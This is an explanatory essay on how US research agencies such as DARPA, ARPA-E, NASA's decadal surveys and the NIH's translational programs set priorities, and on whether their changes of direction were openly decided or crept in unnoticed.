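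Around 1970, during the Vietnam War, Congress required all military research funding to have a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". The rule is usually known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield. ARPA moved away from long-term research towards military applications, and in 1972 it added "Defense" to its name. Heilmeier, who became director in 1975 during this stricter period, emphasised milestones and go/no-go reviews.

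Congress openly wrote the requirement into law, so this was a reorientation rather than mission drift. It may still have made DARPA worse at its original job, because research that prevents a surprise in 20 years often has no specific military function yet.

In 1987, 14 American semiconductor companies formed a joint venture called SEMATECH to improve domestic chip manufacturing. The government matched their money with $100 million a year for five years, paid through DARPA. Industrial competitiveness had become part of the agency's work. From 1992 to 2000, DARPA gave more weight to early-stage research, and for three of those years it again dropped "Defense" from its name.

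Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, said that DARPA should "bridge the gap" between fundamental discoveries and military use. He relied more on go/no-go milestones and ended projects that missed them. DARPA's total budget stayed roughly constant, but the share going to academic researchers fell by half, according to work that Azoulay and colleagues cite. Computer scientists protested that the agency was abandoning the open-ended research that had made it famous.

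The protesters had a stake in the money, and a lower share for universities doesn't prove that DARPA stopped serving the military, since companies can also do research. But milestones favour work with predictable results, and a university laboratory exploring a new idea often cannot promise a result in 12 months. The shift was closer to reorientation than to drift, because the director had authority over the agency and stated his purpose openly. The case for calling it reorientation is weakened by the fact that Congress had not voted on it, as it had on the change around 1970.

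Term limits probably made such changes easier. Tether ran DARPA for more than seven years, longer than a normal manager's term, so he could replace almost everyone who had worked under his predecessor. A permanent staff would have resisted more, for both good and bad reasons. Short appointments make an agency less likely to continue the same work out of habit, but they also reduce opposition to a director who is wrong about its direction.

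### The copies in 2026

Congress and the agencies have copied DARPA for homeland security, intelligence, energy and health. The National Academies' 2017 comparison shows how much the energy version had to adapt.

| Feature in 2017 | DARPA | ARPA-E |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $3 billion | About $280 million |
| Program managers | Nearly 100 | About 15 |
| Main customer | Armed forces and their contractors | None |
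| Outside peer review | None | Advisory |
| Funding of multi-year projects | Year by year | In full at the start |
| Call for ideas outside set programs | Always open | Roughly every three years |

ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of its projects at the start because Congress might give it nothing the following year. This protects research from sudden cuts but leaves little money for a long effort that needs several technologies at once. DARPA can support such an effort through successive programs for decades.

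The Department of Energy, which oversees ARPA-E, can also interfere with its work. In 2018 GAO, the office that audits federal programs for Congress, reported that a departmental review of awards had delayed ARPA-E projects and made staffing difficult. In October 2025, after another review, the department cancelled 321 awards from several offices, including ARPA-E. In the department's announcement, *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that officials had rushed many awards through with inadequate documentation. Such cancellations differ from go/no-go decisions, in which a director ends a project because the team has missed an agreed technical result.

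ARPA-E has survived repeated attempts to abolish it. *ARPA-E Survives Proposed 57% Cut but Loses $110M in Energy Research Funding*, a company blog post by Almeida (2026), reports that Congress gave the agency about $350 million for fiscal 2026, down from $460 million, after the administration had proposed $200 million. The Department of Energy plans an open call and up to two new focused programs for fiscal 2027, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. With 15 directors each creating one program in a three-year term, ARPA-E would normally start about five a year.

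The evaluators judged ARPA-E favourably. E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* reports that the agency has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects, which led to at least 173 new companies. Those companies have raised $15.2 billion from private investors. Grist adds that funded projects were much more likely than rejected ones to win patents and further investment. Part of that gap may be because directors picked the better projects. Patents and investment are also proxies for ARPA-E's purpose, which includes cutting emissions and energy imports. A new battery may take decades to affect either. To support technologies during that time, the committee wants Congress to triple the roughly $40 million a year that ARPA-E spends on bringing its earlier successes closer to market.

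The Department of Homeland Security launched HSARPA in 2002 to find technology for potential users within the department, including Customs and Border Protection, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard. Researchers have studied its projects far less than ARPA-E's. In 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only one quantitative analysis that used an ARPA agency's internal data, which was Goldstein and Kearney's work on ARPA-E.

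ARPA-H, the health version of DARPA, dates from 2022 and asks its program managers Heilmeier's questions in almost the same words as DARPA does (ARPA-H, 2024). Its customers are harder to identify than DARPA's because regulators, doctors, insurers and patients all have to accept a new treatment. Most of its programs are too new for anyone to know whether these groups will accept the results.

Azoulay and colleagues recommend the ARPA model for fields where good ideas have no clear path to market. They contrast energy, which fits this description, with pharmaceuticals, where large companies routinely buy drugs that start-ups have taken through early trials. This suggests that ARPA-H would add little by developing drugs that companies already want. It could do more by developing the quick test for early cancer treatments that companies have left unfunded. Checking the test against patients'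 survival would give a manager a clear final exam, but it would take much longer than a manager's term.

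## Outside reviews and decadal surveys

DARPA gives one manager the power to choose a program's teams and expects results within a few years. A space telescope takes longer to build than any such manager's term, and it has no military user waiting for it. Astronomers and planetary scientists instead work by committee, using decadal surveys to rank their fields' priorities for the coming ten years. Each field's own researchers draw up its survey through the US National Academies, a private non-profit that advises the government and whose reports carried the name National Research Council until 2015.

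### How scientists make a survey

Astronomers produced the first decadal survey in 1964 to plan ground-based telescopes, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *National Academies*. Planetary science and several other fields have since adopted the practice. A 2008 law, now part of the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, requires NASA to commission the surveys. NASA must obtain independent estimates of each mission's lifetime cost "whenever possible", and it must ask each survey committee to name events, such as a steep rise in cost, that would justify reconsidering the committee's ranking.

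For the astronomy survey published in 2021, science panels first chose 24 questions and six areas for discovery. Other panels then judged the projects that might address them. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023), the panel on ultraviolet, visible-light and infrared space telescopes received 67 white papers, which are short submissions from researchers. It also read NASA-funded studies of seven missions, two of them flagships, the largest and most expensive class. A steering committee then combined the panels' advice into a single program. Steven Squyres, who chaired the planetary survey of 2011, describes a similar process in his talk *Vision and Voyages* (2015), with white papers, town hall meetings and open committee sessions.

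The finished ranking goes to NASA and, for ground-based telescopes, to the National Science Foundation. A 2010 law, *Decadal results* in the U.S. Code, requires NASA to "take into account" the surveys when it submits the President's budget request to Congress. The White House budget office can still alter the request, and Congress decides what to spend. Physics Today's *Beyond the decadal surveys* points out that many space scientists wrongly assume the surveys are binding. Officials and legislators value the surveys because they show agreement within a field and because survey members have already rejected the weaker options.

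About five years later, another committee checks how well NASA is following the survey. A 2005 law requires these assessments for each of NASA's science divisions. The mid-term committee can point out that a mission is late or that small projects are losing money to a large one, but its instructions normally forbid it to change the ranking. If NASA wants the ranking changed, it has to ask the Academies to re-examine the priorities.

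### Pricing missions before ranking them

The 2008 law required independent cost estimates because scientists had been ranking missions without knowing what they would cost. The Earth science survey of 2007 had no money for estimates, so its members devised a rough method and applied it to about 30 proposed missions. Randall Friedl, who took part, described the result at a workshop summarised in the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned in Decadal Planning in Space Science* (2013). Even the smallest scientifically credible program exceeded the budget that NASA had told the committee to assume. The missions' supporters then did some "horse-trading" and merged the 30 into 17. Nobody knew what scientific compromises each merger involved, and the merged missions were too complex to price with the rough method.

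At the same workshop, David Bearden of the non-profit Aerospace Corporation said that the old process had lost credibility with Congress, the White House and the government's auditors because they did not believe that scientists understood their own proposals well enough to estimate the costs. Bearden's employer produces the independent estimates, so he had an interest in saying this, but the scientists on his panel largely agreed that the estimates were necessary.

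The National Academies' *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015) explains how the Aerospace Corporation estimates a mission's cost. Its engineers compare each part of a proposed spacecraft with similar parts that have already flown. They look for technology still in development and for schedules shorter than earlier missions needed, then convert each risk into money. For example, if a spacecraft will probably become heavy enough to need a bigger rocket, they add the price of that rocket. This produces a range of possible costs, each with a probability. Survey committees have usually used the 70th percentile, the figure that a mission has a 70% chance of staying below.

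Past missions justify this pessimism. In a sample of 20 missions from 2008 to 2010, costs grew by 56% and schedules by 38%. Suppose a committee expects $6 billion for the decade and ranks three missions that their designers estimate at $2 billion each. If costs grow by 56%, each mission will cost $3.1 billion, and the money will run out before the second is finished. A committee that knew this beforehand could choose one of the three and spend the remaining $2.9 billion on smaller missions.

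The estimates had their clearest effect on the planetary survey of 2011. Supporters of the Jupiter Europa Orbiter, a mission to a moon that may have an ocean under its ice, said it would cost $3.4 billion. The independent estimates were $4.7 billion for the orbiter and $3.5 billion for a rover that would collect rock samples on Mars. The committee ranked these two as its top flagships but decided that neither was worth its price. It recommended capping the rover at $2.5 billion and limiting the orbiter to the most important questions about Europa. Scott Hubbard, a member of the committee, told the workshop that engineers had since found good versions of both missions for about half the estimated cost.

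Hubbard spoke too soon, because the promised halving of costs did not happen. The rover, Perseverance, cost about $2.7 billion, and the Europa mission had cost about $5 billion by the time it launched in 2024. Both missions flew, and inflation explains part of the increase. The cheaper designs were also early designs, which tend to grow in cost.

Independent pricing also changed what scientists proposed. One workshop participant said that supporters of some small solar missions had apparently enlarged them, because only larger missions got an independent cost estimate and the attention that came with it. The Academies' 2015 review warned that defining a mission in great detail to get a more accurate cost estimate "can stifle creative approaches". Bearden added that the cost estimates were far less uncertain than the budgets that committees were told to assume.

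### What became of the top choices

Astronomers' top-ranked large space missions have a good record of being built and a poor record of being built on time.

| Survey published | Top-ranked large space mission | Launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Chandra, an X-ray telescope | 1999 | 17 years |
| 1991 | Spitzer, an infrared telescope | 2003 | 12 years |
| 2001 | James Webb, a larger infrared telescope | 2021 | 20 years |
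| 2010 | Roman, a wide-view infrared telescope | 2026 | 16 years |

All four flew, after an average wait of about 16 years. Chandra and Spitzer were smaller than the committees had recommended. Ground telescopes have done less well. The Rubin Observatory in Chile, the top-ranked ground project of 2010, released its first images in 2025, but no American observatory has yet finished the giant telescope that astronomers ranked first among ground projects in 2001.

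The James Webb telescope is the best-known example of a low early estimate. The committee that ranked it first in 2001 expected it to cost about $1 billion, but shortly before launch Aerospace America put its development cost at $8.8 billion, more than five times the estimate even after inflation. The committee had therefore ranked Webb above other projects partly because of a price that was far too low. Webb's delay also held back the rest of astronomy, since the United States launched no flagship telescope between 2003 and Webb. A later National Academies study of large missions found that the overruns on Webb and the Mars rover Curiosity had affected other missions funded by the same divisions.

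An independent estimate put Roman's cost at about $1.6 billion, and the 2010 committee expected it to launch in 2020. CBS News' *Roman Space Telescope, NASA's next "great observatory," poised for Sunday launch* (2026) gives its cost as $4.3 billion. Some of the increase paid for a better telescope, with a much larger mirror than the one the committee priced and an extra instrument for photographing planets around other stars. NASA described the launch on 30 August 2026 as ahead of schedule and on budget. That is true of the plan NASA adopted after settling the design, but Roman launched six years later than the survey had proposed.

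It is hard to say how much the rankings helped. NASA was already studying Webb before the 2001 survey, and a mission that most astronomers want might be built without a survey. Roman is the best evidence that a high rank protects a mission. Space Daily's *People who have followed NASA’s Roman Space Telescope from its late-1990s conceptual roots* (2026) counts three White House proposals to end it, and Congress kept funding it each time. Jamie Dunn, who managed the project for eight years, says in *Trump tried to scrap NASA's Roman Space Telescope last year* (2026) that the President's budget gave it nothing in at least half of those years. He told a National Academies committee that this happens.

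The 2021 committee tried to avoid repeating the problems with Webb. SpaceNews reported that the committee's first choice was a space telescope costing about $11 billion that would not fly until the early 2040s. The committee wanted NASA to develop the technology for this and later flagships before committing to build them. This may produce better estimates, but it also means many of the astronomers who ranked the telescope first will have retired before anyone uses it.

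### Deciding when a working mission should end

A spacecraft often keeps working long after it has done what NASA built it to do. NASA then uses senior reviews, which its science divisions now hold about every three years, to decide whether to keep paying the people who operate it and study its data. Each team proposes what it would do with more time and what that would cost. A panel of outside scientists grades the proposals, and NASA officials decide which missions to extend, which to run on less money and which to switch off.

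Senior reviews are similar to DARPA's go/no-go milestones, except that the panel judges what a mission could still do. The panel ignores the spacecraft's original cost, which guards against continuing a mission just because it was expensive to build. The reviews seldom end a mission. In 2022 NASA reviewed eight planetary missions and extended all of them. This may be sensible, because running a spacecraft costs far less than building one, so even modest results can justify another three years. But because the reviews nearly always lead to an extension, they give little evidence that NASA would end a mission that had stopped being useful.

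Congress seems to trust senior reviews more than the administration's budget requests for setting science priorities. The fiscal 2026 request led NASA to prepare plans for ending 19 working missions. In November 2026, Senate appropriators endorsed senior reviews as the way to set those priorities, according to The Planetary Society.

### Plans for particle physics and fusion

Particle physicists also rank their projects, but the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation give them budget limits at the start. Their panel has to say what the field should do if money grows and if it stays tight.

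Budget limits can lead a field to recommend dropping some of its own work. In 2014 the panel told the Department of Energy to fold its program on muon accelerators, a new type of particle collider, into general accelerator research. It also suggested talking to foreign partners about ending the program's main experiment early. In 2023 the next panel called for new research towards a muon collider, so physicists wanted back an alternative they had given up to protect more urgent projects. Fusion researchers had also wanted alternatives back after the department dropped other designs in favour of the tokamak. The 2014 recommendation was easier to defend than the department's fusion cuts, because the physicists had argued for it in public.

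The 2023 panel followed its budget instructions and agreed on a ranking. Its first choice for a new project was CMB-S4, a set of telescopes to study the oldest light in the universe. But the National Science Foundation declined to move the project to the next design stage in 2024, and in 2025 the foundation and the Department of Energy both withdrew their support.

Fusion researchers wrote their own long-range plan in 2020. Hundreds of scientists first discussed priorities through the American Physical Society, and the Department of Energy's fusion advisory committee then turned their work into a plan for three possible budgets. The researchers recommended moving the program towards the materials and technology needed for a power plant, work that had suffered after the department made fusion a science program in 1996. This was unusual because many of them worked on plasma physics and would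 have to share money with materials researchers. In 2025 the department replaced its separate advisory committees for fusion and particle physics with one committee for all its science programs, so it is unclear who will commission the next plans.

### Mars Sample Return

Planetary scientists have twice ranked returning rocks from Mars as their top priority. The 2011 survey committee split the work into three missions: one to collect the samples, another to launch them from Mars and a third to carry them to Earth. In a comment on NASA Watch's *Beyond the decadal surveys* (2019), a reader objected that only the collecting mission fell within the ten years the committee was meant to plan. The reader argued that once NASA had built it, refusing to pay for the others would be "virtually impossible", committing the government to spend $5 billion or more.

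The 2022 survey shows how strong that commitment had become. Its committee assumed that completing the program would cost $5.3 billion, and set a rule that NASA should ask the White House and Congress for extra money if the cost rose by 20% or more. Congress had wanted rules like this to help NASA decide when to reconsider a priority, but this one protected the priority when its cost rose. In 2023 an independent review board estimated that the program would cost between $8 billion and $11 billion.

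In January 2026, the House voted 397–28 and the Senate 82–15 for a spending bill that rejected a proposed 47% cut to NASA's science funding (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*), but the same bill dropped Mars Sample Return in its existing form. In *Experts push back against cancellation of NASA's Mars sample return project*, Victoria Hamilton, who chaired a group representing Mars scientists, calls the decision an admission that returning the samples "is too hard for the United States".

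In April the White House also proposed ending the program in its fiscal 2027 request, together with more than 40 missions it called "low priority", according to Newsmax (2026). The cancellation had already begun, but the request went much further than Congress had and would have cut science from $7.25 billion to $3.9 billion. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, defended the plan at a House hearing, saying that "we haven't canceled anything yet" and that NASA could redesign many of the missions to be faster and cheaper (MeriTalk, *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Over NASA Budget Cuts, Missing Operating Plan*).

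Appropriators in both chambers have resisted the White House's proposed cuts. In May a House committee approved $6 billion for science, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. In November senators proposed $7.43 billion and rejected all 53 mission closures that The Planetary Society counts in the White House plan. They also told NASA to start work on a Uranus orbiter and probe, which the 2022 survey ranked first among new flagships. They offered $300 million for the telescope that astronomers ranked first in 2021. The new Congress will probably have to settle the final budget in 2027.

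*Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* reports that the senators would revive Mars Sample Return only as part of the human exploration program, and no longer as "a standalone science mission". If their version becomes law, the change will be a reorientation, because the senators have openly stated the new purpose. But engineers preparing for astronauts may choose a different landing system from engineers who only want the rocks. Perseverance's samples are still on Mars, and Brown (2026), in *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled*, notes that NASA has no approved mission to fetch them.

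The Roman Space Telescope and Mars Sample Return each ranked first in a decadal survey, and the White House tried to cancel both. Congress saved Roman, whose cost had stabilized, but gave up Mars Sample Return after its estimated cost had roughly doubled. Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that a high ranking helps a mission survive a proposed cancellation and helps less when the mission's cost is out of control.

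### Whether surveys protect incumbents

Critics can argue that a survey mainly protects the people who write it. Each of NASA's science divisions has its own survey, so an astronomy committee doesn't have to ask whether the money would do more good in planetary science. Members also have little reason to recommend a smaller field. When the 2021 astronomy committee considered four flagship designs, it asked NASA to fund spacecraft inspired by all four, according to Aerospace America. Michael Freilich, who then ran NASA's Earth science division, told the 2012 workshop that surveys try to build a community, argue for its budget and guide managers, and that these purposes tend to conflict. A committee that wants Congress to spend more on its field will find it hard to tell managers which parts of the field to close.

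An established ranking can also keep out new ideas. The National Academies' *Beneficial Aspects of NRC Decadal Surveys* raises the concern that a ranking of specific projects can become "static and inflexible", leaving little room for setbacks or discoveries. An astronomer with a better idea in 2012 had to wait until the next survey to compete with Roman for the top rank.

Defenders of the surveys reply that the alternative is worse. In the National Research Council's *Decadal Science Strategy Surveys* (2007), a workshop summary, participants predicted "lots of parochial lobbying for individual programs" if the surveys stopped. Without an agreed list, each team would lobby its own members of Congress, and a mission might win because of where it would be built. Congress chose the Space Launch System in much this way, without a survey committee to rank it against other rockets.

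The evidence supports both sides because they are talking about different groups. Surveys are fairly good at restraining the supporters of a single mission. The 2011 planetary committee refused to back its two favourite missions at their estimated prices, which a team lobbying for its own spacecraft would probably not have done. Surveys are much worse at restraining a whole field. Augustine's committees, by contrast, could tell NASA that its plans did not fit its budget partly because their members did not all depend on the same program.

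A field's self-interest matters less in astronomy than it would in mission-oriented research. The public pays for telescopes mostly to learn about the universe, and astronomers are well placed to judge which telescope would teach them the most. In cancer research, what scientists most want to study may differ from what patients need. If cancer biologists had written a survey in 1990, they might well have ranked better mouse tumours near the top, since many had built their careers on mice.

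## NIH's attempts to bring research back to patients

Astronomers' surveys work partly because astronomers and the public mostly want the same things from telescopes. The NIH differs because the public funds it to improve health, while panels of scientists rank most of the proposals it receives. Since 2003, its directors have tried several times to bring its research closer to patients.

### The gap between laboratory and clinic

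The reforms share a diagnosis that laboratory discoveries reach patients slowly or never. *Clinical and Translational Science Awards Program*, a leaflet from NCATS, the NIH centre that now runs the largest of the reforms, says: "Turning scientific discoveries into health benefits takes too long." The complaint is older than the reforms. *Metrics Producing Science*, a history by Molldrem, Moses and colleagues of how officials have evaluated this work, quotes an NIH director who wrote of a "translational gap" in 1975.

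Suppose a biologist finds a protein that drives a kidney disease. Before any patient benefits, somebody must make a compound that blocks the protein, show that it is reasonably safe, design a trial, get it past an ethics board and recruit patients. Doctors must then adopt the treatment. The biologist has no training in these steps, and her university promotes her for publishing papers. A drug company might take over, but most consider the idea too risky at this stage. Neither therefore has much reason to do translational research, which turns laboratory findings into treatments that patients receive.

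The diagnosis is only partly right. Most new cancer drugs fail because they don't work well enough, and if the protein a drug targets turns out not to matter much in people, getting the drug to the clinic faster means it fails sooner. A reform could speed up the move from laboratory to clinic, or it could improve the evidence used to decide what moves forward. For most of two decades, the NIH put its effort into speeding up the move.

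### The Roadmap, the awards and the new centre

Elias Zerhouni, then director of the NIH, announced the NIH Roadmap for Medical Research in 2003, and funding began in fiscal 2004. Most NIH institutes focus on one organ or group of diseases, so none had much reason to pay for tools that all of them needed. Under the Roadmap, they pooled roughly 1% of their budgets to fund shared tools, teams drawn from several disciplines, and an overhaul of clinical research. Zerhouni wanted scientists to attempt projects too large or too risky for a single institute. Congress made the pool permanent in 2006.

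The Clinical and Translational Science Awards, which began that year, came out of the Roadmap. They replaced the hospital research units that the NIH had funded for more than 40 years, where investigators could run studies on patients. Under a five-year agreement, a university becomes a "hub" and offers its researchers statisticians, data systems, help with regulators and small pilot grants. Hubs also pay part of the salaries of young scientists who want to work between laboratory and clinic. The biologist with the kidney protein could now find someone on her own campus who knew how to design a trial, and the NIH hoped she would start thinking about the trial earlier.

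The CTSA program grew from 12 hubs to 61 in seven years. The Institute of Medicine's *The CTSA Program at NIH* (2013) gives its 2012 budget as $461 million, with hubs receiving between $4 million and $23 million a year. NCATS (2026) plans 53 awards for fiscal 2027. The Clinical Research Forum, which lobbies for this kind of research, reports that a draft spending bill would hold the program at $629.56 million. After inflation, that is about the same as its 2012 budget, or slightly less.

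By 2010 Francis Collins, the NIH's director, wanted a centre that would study how discoveries become treatments as a scientific problem in its own right. Some delays are the same for every disease. Kidney researchers and depression researchers both need to know whether a compound will damage the liver, and both lose months while hospitals approve a trial one by one. An institute responsible for one disease gets only part of the benefit of solving such a problem, so it tends not to work on it.

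That December the NIH's management review board voted 12 to 1 to create the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS). To make room, the NIH would abolish the centre that ran the awards. Jeremy Berg, whose institute funds much of the country's basic biology, cast the only vote against. He thought the NIH was moving too fast, and he later resigned. Members of Congress from both parties also objected. Congress let the new centre open in late 2011 but ordered an independent review of the awards, which now take up about two-thirds of the centre's budget. NCATS's *Budget Overview* gives the President's request for fiscal 2027 as $873 million, while the draft bill would provide $954 million.

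### What the evaluators measured

*NIH Administration of the Clinical and Translational Science Awards Program*, a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, examined how NIH officials supervised the first 38 awards, made from 2006 through 2008. The files for only one of the 38 showed that staff had compared the hub's achievements with its goals. Six files mentioned goals that a hub could not meet, and only one of the six included a note on what had been done about it. Most progress reports were late. Staff who never compared results with goals would not have noticed if a hub was failing, though the poor records do not prove that any hub was.

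The first national evaluation, by the consulting firm Westat, appeared in 2012. According to Molldrem and colleagues, it assessed whether universities had become better equipped to do this kind of research, and Westat stressed that it had not examined whether the program improved anyone's health.

The Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the National Academies, conducted the review that Congress had ordered. Its 13-member committee heard testimony from hubs and other interested groups, and read the literature and Westat's reports. It concluded that the awards were contributing significantly to clinical and translational research and were "a worthwhile investment". It credited the program with giving such research a home in universities, and counted 970 scholars and trainees on the program's two training grants in fiscal 2011. But it complained that the hubs had no common measures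 of progress by which to hold the program to account, and asked for measures that went beyond papers and grants.

An advisory group took up that recommendation in 2014. It said NCATS needed to define what makes someone a translational scientist, but left the details of the measures to NIH staff (SC CTSI's *NCATS Council Working Group Releases Findings In Response to IOM Report* (2014)). NCATS then tried several measures and fully adopted three: how long a hub's ethics board took to review a study, how many papers came out of its pilot grants, and whether its trainees stayed in the field. Each hub had to fill five roles for this work, including a "project champion" and someone in charge of the scorecard software, which came to some 300 roles across about 60 hubs. NCATS dropped the common measures in 2022 and told the hubs to evaluate themselves.

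Of the three, review time affects patients most directly. Suppose a trial involves 40 hospitals, and each ethics board takes 60 days on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If the trial cannot start in full until the last board approves, it waits about 103 days. If all 40 hospitals accept one board's decision, it waits 60. NCATS backed an agreement that lets hospitals do this, and more than 1,300 institutions had signed it by 2025. Saving six weeks on every large trial is useful, but it is a small gain compared with the decade or more that a new drug usually takes.

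*The rocky road to translational science* (Hak, Lee and Woo, 2023) is the most demanding test of whether the awards changed scientists' behaviour. It used publication data from 115 American research universities to identify basic science with translational features, a narrower category than translational research as a whole. Winning an award did not clearly lead a university to produce more of this work. The investigators whom the program supported directly had already been doing more of it than their colleagues and did not change much afterwards, so the NIH seems to have paid them to continue what they were already doing. Publication data would not show whether trials started sooner, so the result leaves open whether the hubs' practical help was worth the money.

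None of these evaluations counted treatments. The program grew gradually, so evaluators could have compared the first 12 universities with those that joined later or never joined, looking at how often their discoveries reached patients. In 2013 it was too early for that comparison, since Casgevy took about 15 years to get from a genetic survey to approval. Its absence is harder to excuse after 20 years at roughly half a billion dollars a year. Yet Molldrem and colleagues describe a broad consensus among the program's leaders that the field still does not know how to measure its overall effect on medicine.

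### Whether the reform drifted too

Most of the evidence that people did collect is the kind the Institute of Medicine had asked them to go beyond. *Academic influencers* counts 30,217 papers that acknowledge the program's training grants and finds that they were cited about twice as often as comparable NIH-funded papers. *Scholarly Productivity Evaluation of KL2 Scholars Using Bibliometrics and Federal Follow-on Funding* follows 143 of the program's young scholars at three universities and judges them by their papers, citations and later federal grants. Committees choose these scholars for their promise, so they would probably have done well anyway. According to the diagnosis behind the reform, papers, citations and grants were also the rewards that had drawn scientists away from patients.

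Molldrem and his co-authors work at a university with a hub. They disclose that studying the field is one of the hub's objectives, and that their history of its evaluations will count towards the hub's results.

The subject of the research has also changed. *Distinguishing between translational science and translational research in CTSA pilot studies* explains that the NIH's latest call for applications requires a hub's pilot studies to investigate a scientific or operational principle behind some step of translation. A small study that moves the kidney drug towards patients no longer qualifies unless it also yields a lesson about how drugs in general reach them. The requirement is defensible because a general lesson could help with many diseases, but it adds a step, since somebody has to apply the lesson before any patient benefits from it.

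The NIH wrote this last change into a public funding call, so by the definition used for the other programs it is a reorientation. Training people and building facilities were never drift, because the awards promised both from the beginning. The case for drift is stronger for the measures, which were meant to show whether discoveries reached patients sooner. Apart from review time, the program settled on things any university department already counts. Merton described a similar pattern among officials. Still, no one hid the problem, and the program's evaluators have kept asking for better measures. One scheme now in use lists 30 kinds of benefit to look for, including effects on the health of patients and communities, though it leaves the exact measures open.

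### Removing the mouse as gatekeeper

The awards did not address which findings deserve a trial, and that choice still depended heavily on results in mice. Christopher Austin, who directed NCATS for most of its first decade, echoed Klausner's remark about curing mice when he said that cancer "has been cured a thousand times", according to an excerpt published by the Genetic Literacy Project.

Congress acted first. In 2022, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 removed the requirement that companies test a drug on animals before the FDA would license it. The act allowed other methods but did not forbid animal tests (Christensen, 2026, *The push to end animal testing is gaining steam*). Companies did not rush to change, since a firm with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake will usually submit the kind of evidence that regulators have accepted before.

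In April 2025 the FDA published a plan for using fewer animals in safety studies, and that year the NIH said it would stop issuing funding calls devoted exclusively to animal models of human disease (The Scientist's *NIH Signals a Shift Away from Animal Testing With $150M Investment*). Scientists can still propose their own mouse experiments. In March 2026 the NIH awarded $150 million to develop alternatives, chiefly organoids (small clumps of human tissue grown from patients' cells or stem cells), chips lined with living cells, and computer models. The FDA issued draft guidance at the same time. An FDA official said there were no plans to give faster reviews to companies that used the new methods, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives*.

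On 21 September 2026 the NIH announced what it called its biggest push yet. It will spend $88 million, from a fund that has often paid for animal facilities, on ten building projects, and it will set up a laboratory that combines organoids with robots. It is also recruiting grant reviewers who know the human-based methods. The new reviewers may matter more than the buildings if Azra Raza's experience is typical. The reviewers who turned down her work on patients' cells wanted to see it in mice first. Together the two announcements come to $238 million, only 0.5% of what the NIH spends in a year.

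The NIH also asked universities whether they could report each year how many vertebrate animals they use, which means it has been trying to reduce a number it does not know. This is the main complaint in *NIH Is Investing in NAMs, But Will Animals Be Spared?* by Rise for Animals, a group that campaigns against animal experiments. The group has a point as far as sparing animals is concerned, which is one of the aims and one that American opinion has moved towards. In 2001, 65% of Americans told Gallup that medical testing on animals was morally acceptable, and by last year only 47% did. But using fewer animals would not show that drugs which pass the new tests are more likely to help patients.

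Someone has to check the new tests against results in people. R&D World's *When can organoids help pharma make the leap* describes a case in which animal tests missed a fatal side effect. In 1993 a hepatitis drug called fialuridine, which had shown no sign of liver trouble in mice, rats, dogs or monkeys, caused acute liver failure in seven of 15 trial participants, and five died. Researchers have since tried human liver chips on 27 drugs whose effects on the liver are known. The chips caught 87% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but 27 drugs are few. Zero false alarms on 27 harmless drugs would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of around 10%, and some of these drugs were harmful, so the evidence on false alarms is weaker than that.

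The liver chip also tests safety, which is the main focus of the FDA's guidance. In cancer research, however, mouse tests were worst at predicting whether a drug would work. Organoids grown from patients' tumours have predicted responses to treatment in some settings, but researchers still struggle to include an immune system, a fault organoids share with the grafted mouse. The draft guidance also lets companies submit data from methods that nobody has formally validated, provided that the method suits the question and reflects human biology. This will bring in new methods faster, but it could also repeat the history of the mouse tests unless someone is responsible for checking the results against what later happens to patients. This check is more feasible now, because companies will be submitting both kinds of data for years.

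### Goals for health instead of grants

Neil Thakur notes that NIH reviewers score an application by its likely influence on its research field, which is only part of the agency's mission. He proposes that each institute have an "impact goal" for health that patients and doctors help pick. He would start by setting aside 20% of NIH's budget for these goals.

In his example, depression, the mental health institute would fund work on three timescales at once: getting existing treatments to everyone who needs them, developing new drugs, and doing basic research that might take decades to produce benefits. It would report progress on dates announced beforehand. This addresses a weakness of the 2015 cancer target, which had a date but no separate budget and no interim results to judge it by.

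Twenty percent of the NIH's current budget is about $9.5 billion a year, roughly 15 times what the awards receive. But Thakur expects that much of what an agency already spends would count towards its goal. An institute could therefore reach 20% by relabelling grants without changing its research. A stricter version would count only projects that the institute would drop if they stopped contributing to the goal.

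The other difficulty, as with the genome project's medical promises, is that research agencies don't fully control the outcome. The number of Americans who suffer from depression depends on insurers, employers and much else besides the mental health institute's work, so it could rise even if the research went well. Thakur wants agencies that pay for care or approve drugs to share in the planning, which would help. He also warns that a funder as large as the NIH can skew a whole field, and cites its long preference for one theory of Alzheimer's disease. He would therefore set goals for patients' outcomes and leave the choice of theory open.

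For fiscal 2026, the administration instead proposed merging 19 of the NIH's institutes and centres into eight, with cuts of between 21% and 44% for each of the eight. Congress kept the existing structure and gave the agency $47.5 billion, 1% more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The institutes that Thakur wants to give goals to therefore still exist.

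### The case for leaving the money with basic research

Many basic scientists think programs like these spend money on the wrong stage of research. They fear that a manager who favours projects close to a treatment will pass over the next discovery like the one behind checkpoint inhibitors. In 2011, opponents of NCATS also asked why it deserved so much money before anyone had shown that it could speed anything up. Molldrem and colleagues cite other scholars' criticism that universities end up bearing the risk of early drug development, so that companies can buy in once the risk has passed.

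The usual reply is that the sums are small, and it is hard to call them a drain. From 2017 through 2021 the NIH committed $97 billion to basic research and $28 billion to clinical trials and related work, according to GAO's *Better Data Will Improve Understanding of Federal Contributions to Drug Development* (2023). The translational awards take 1.3% of the agency's budget, and part of that replaced money already going to the old hospital units.

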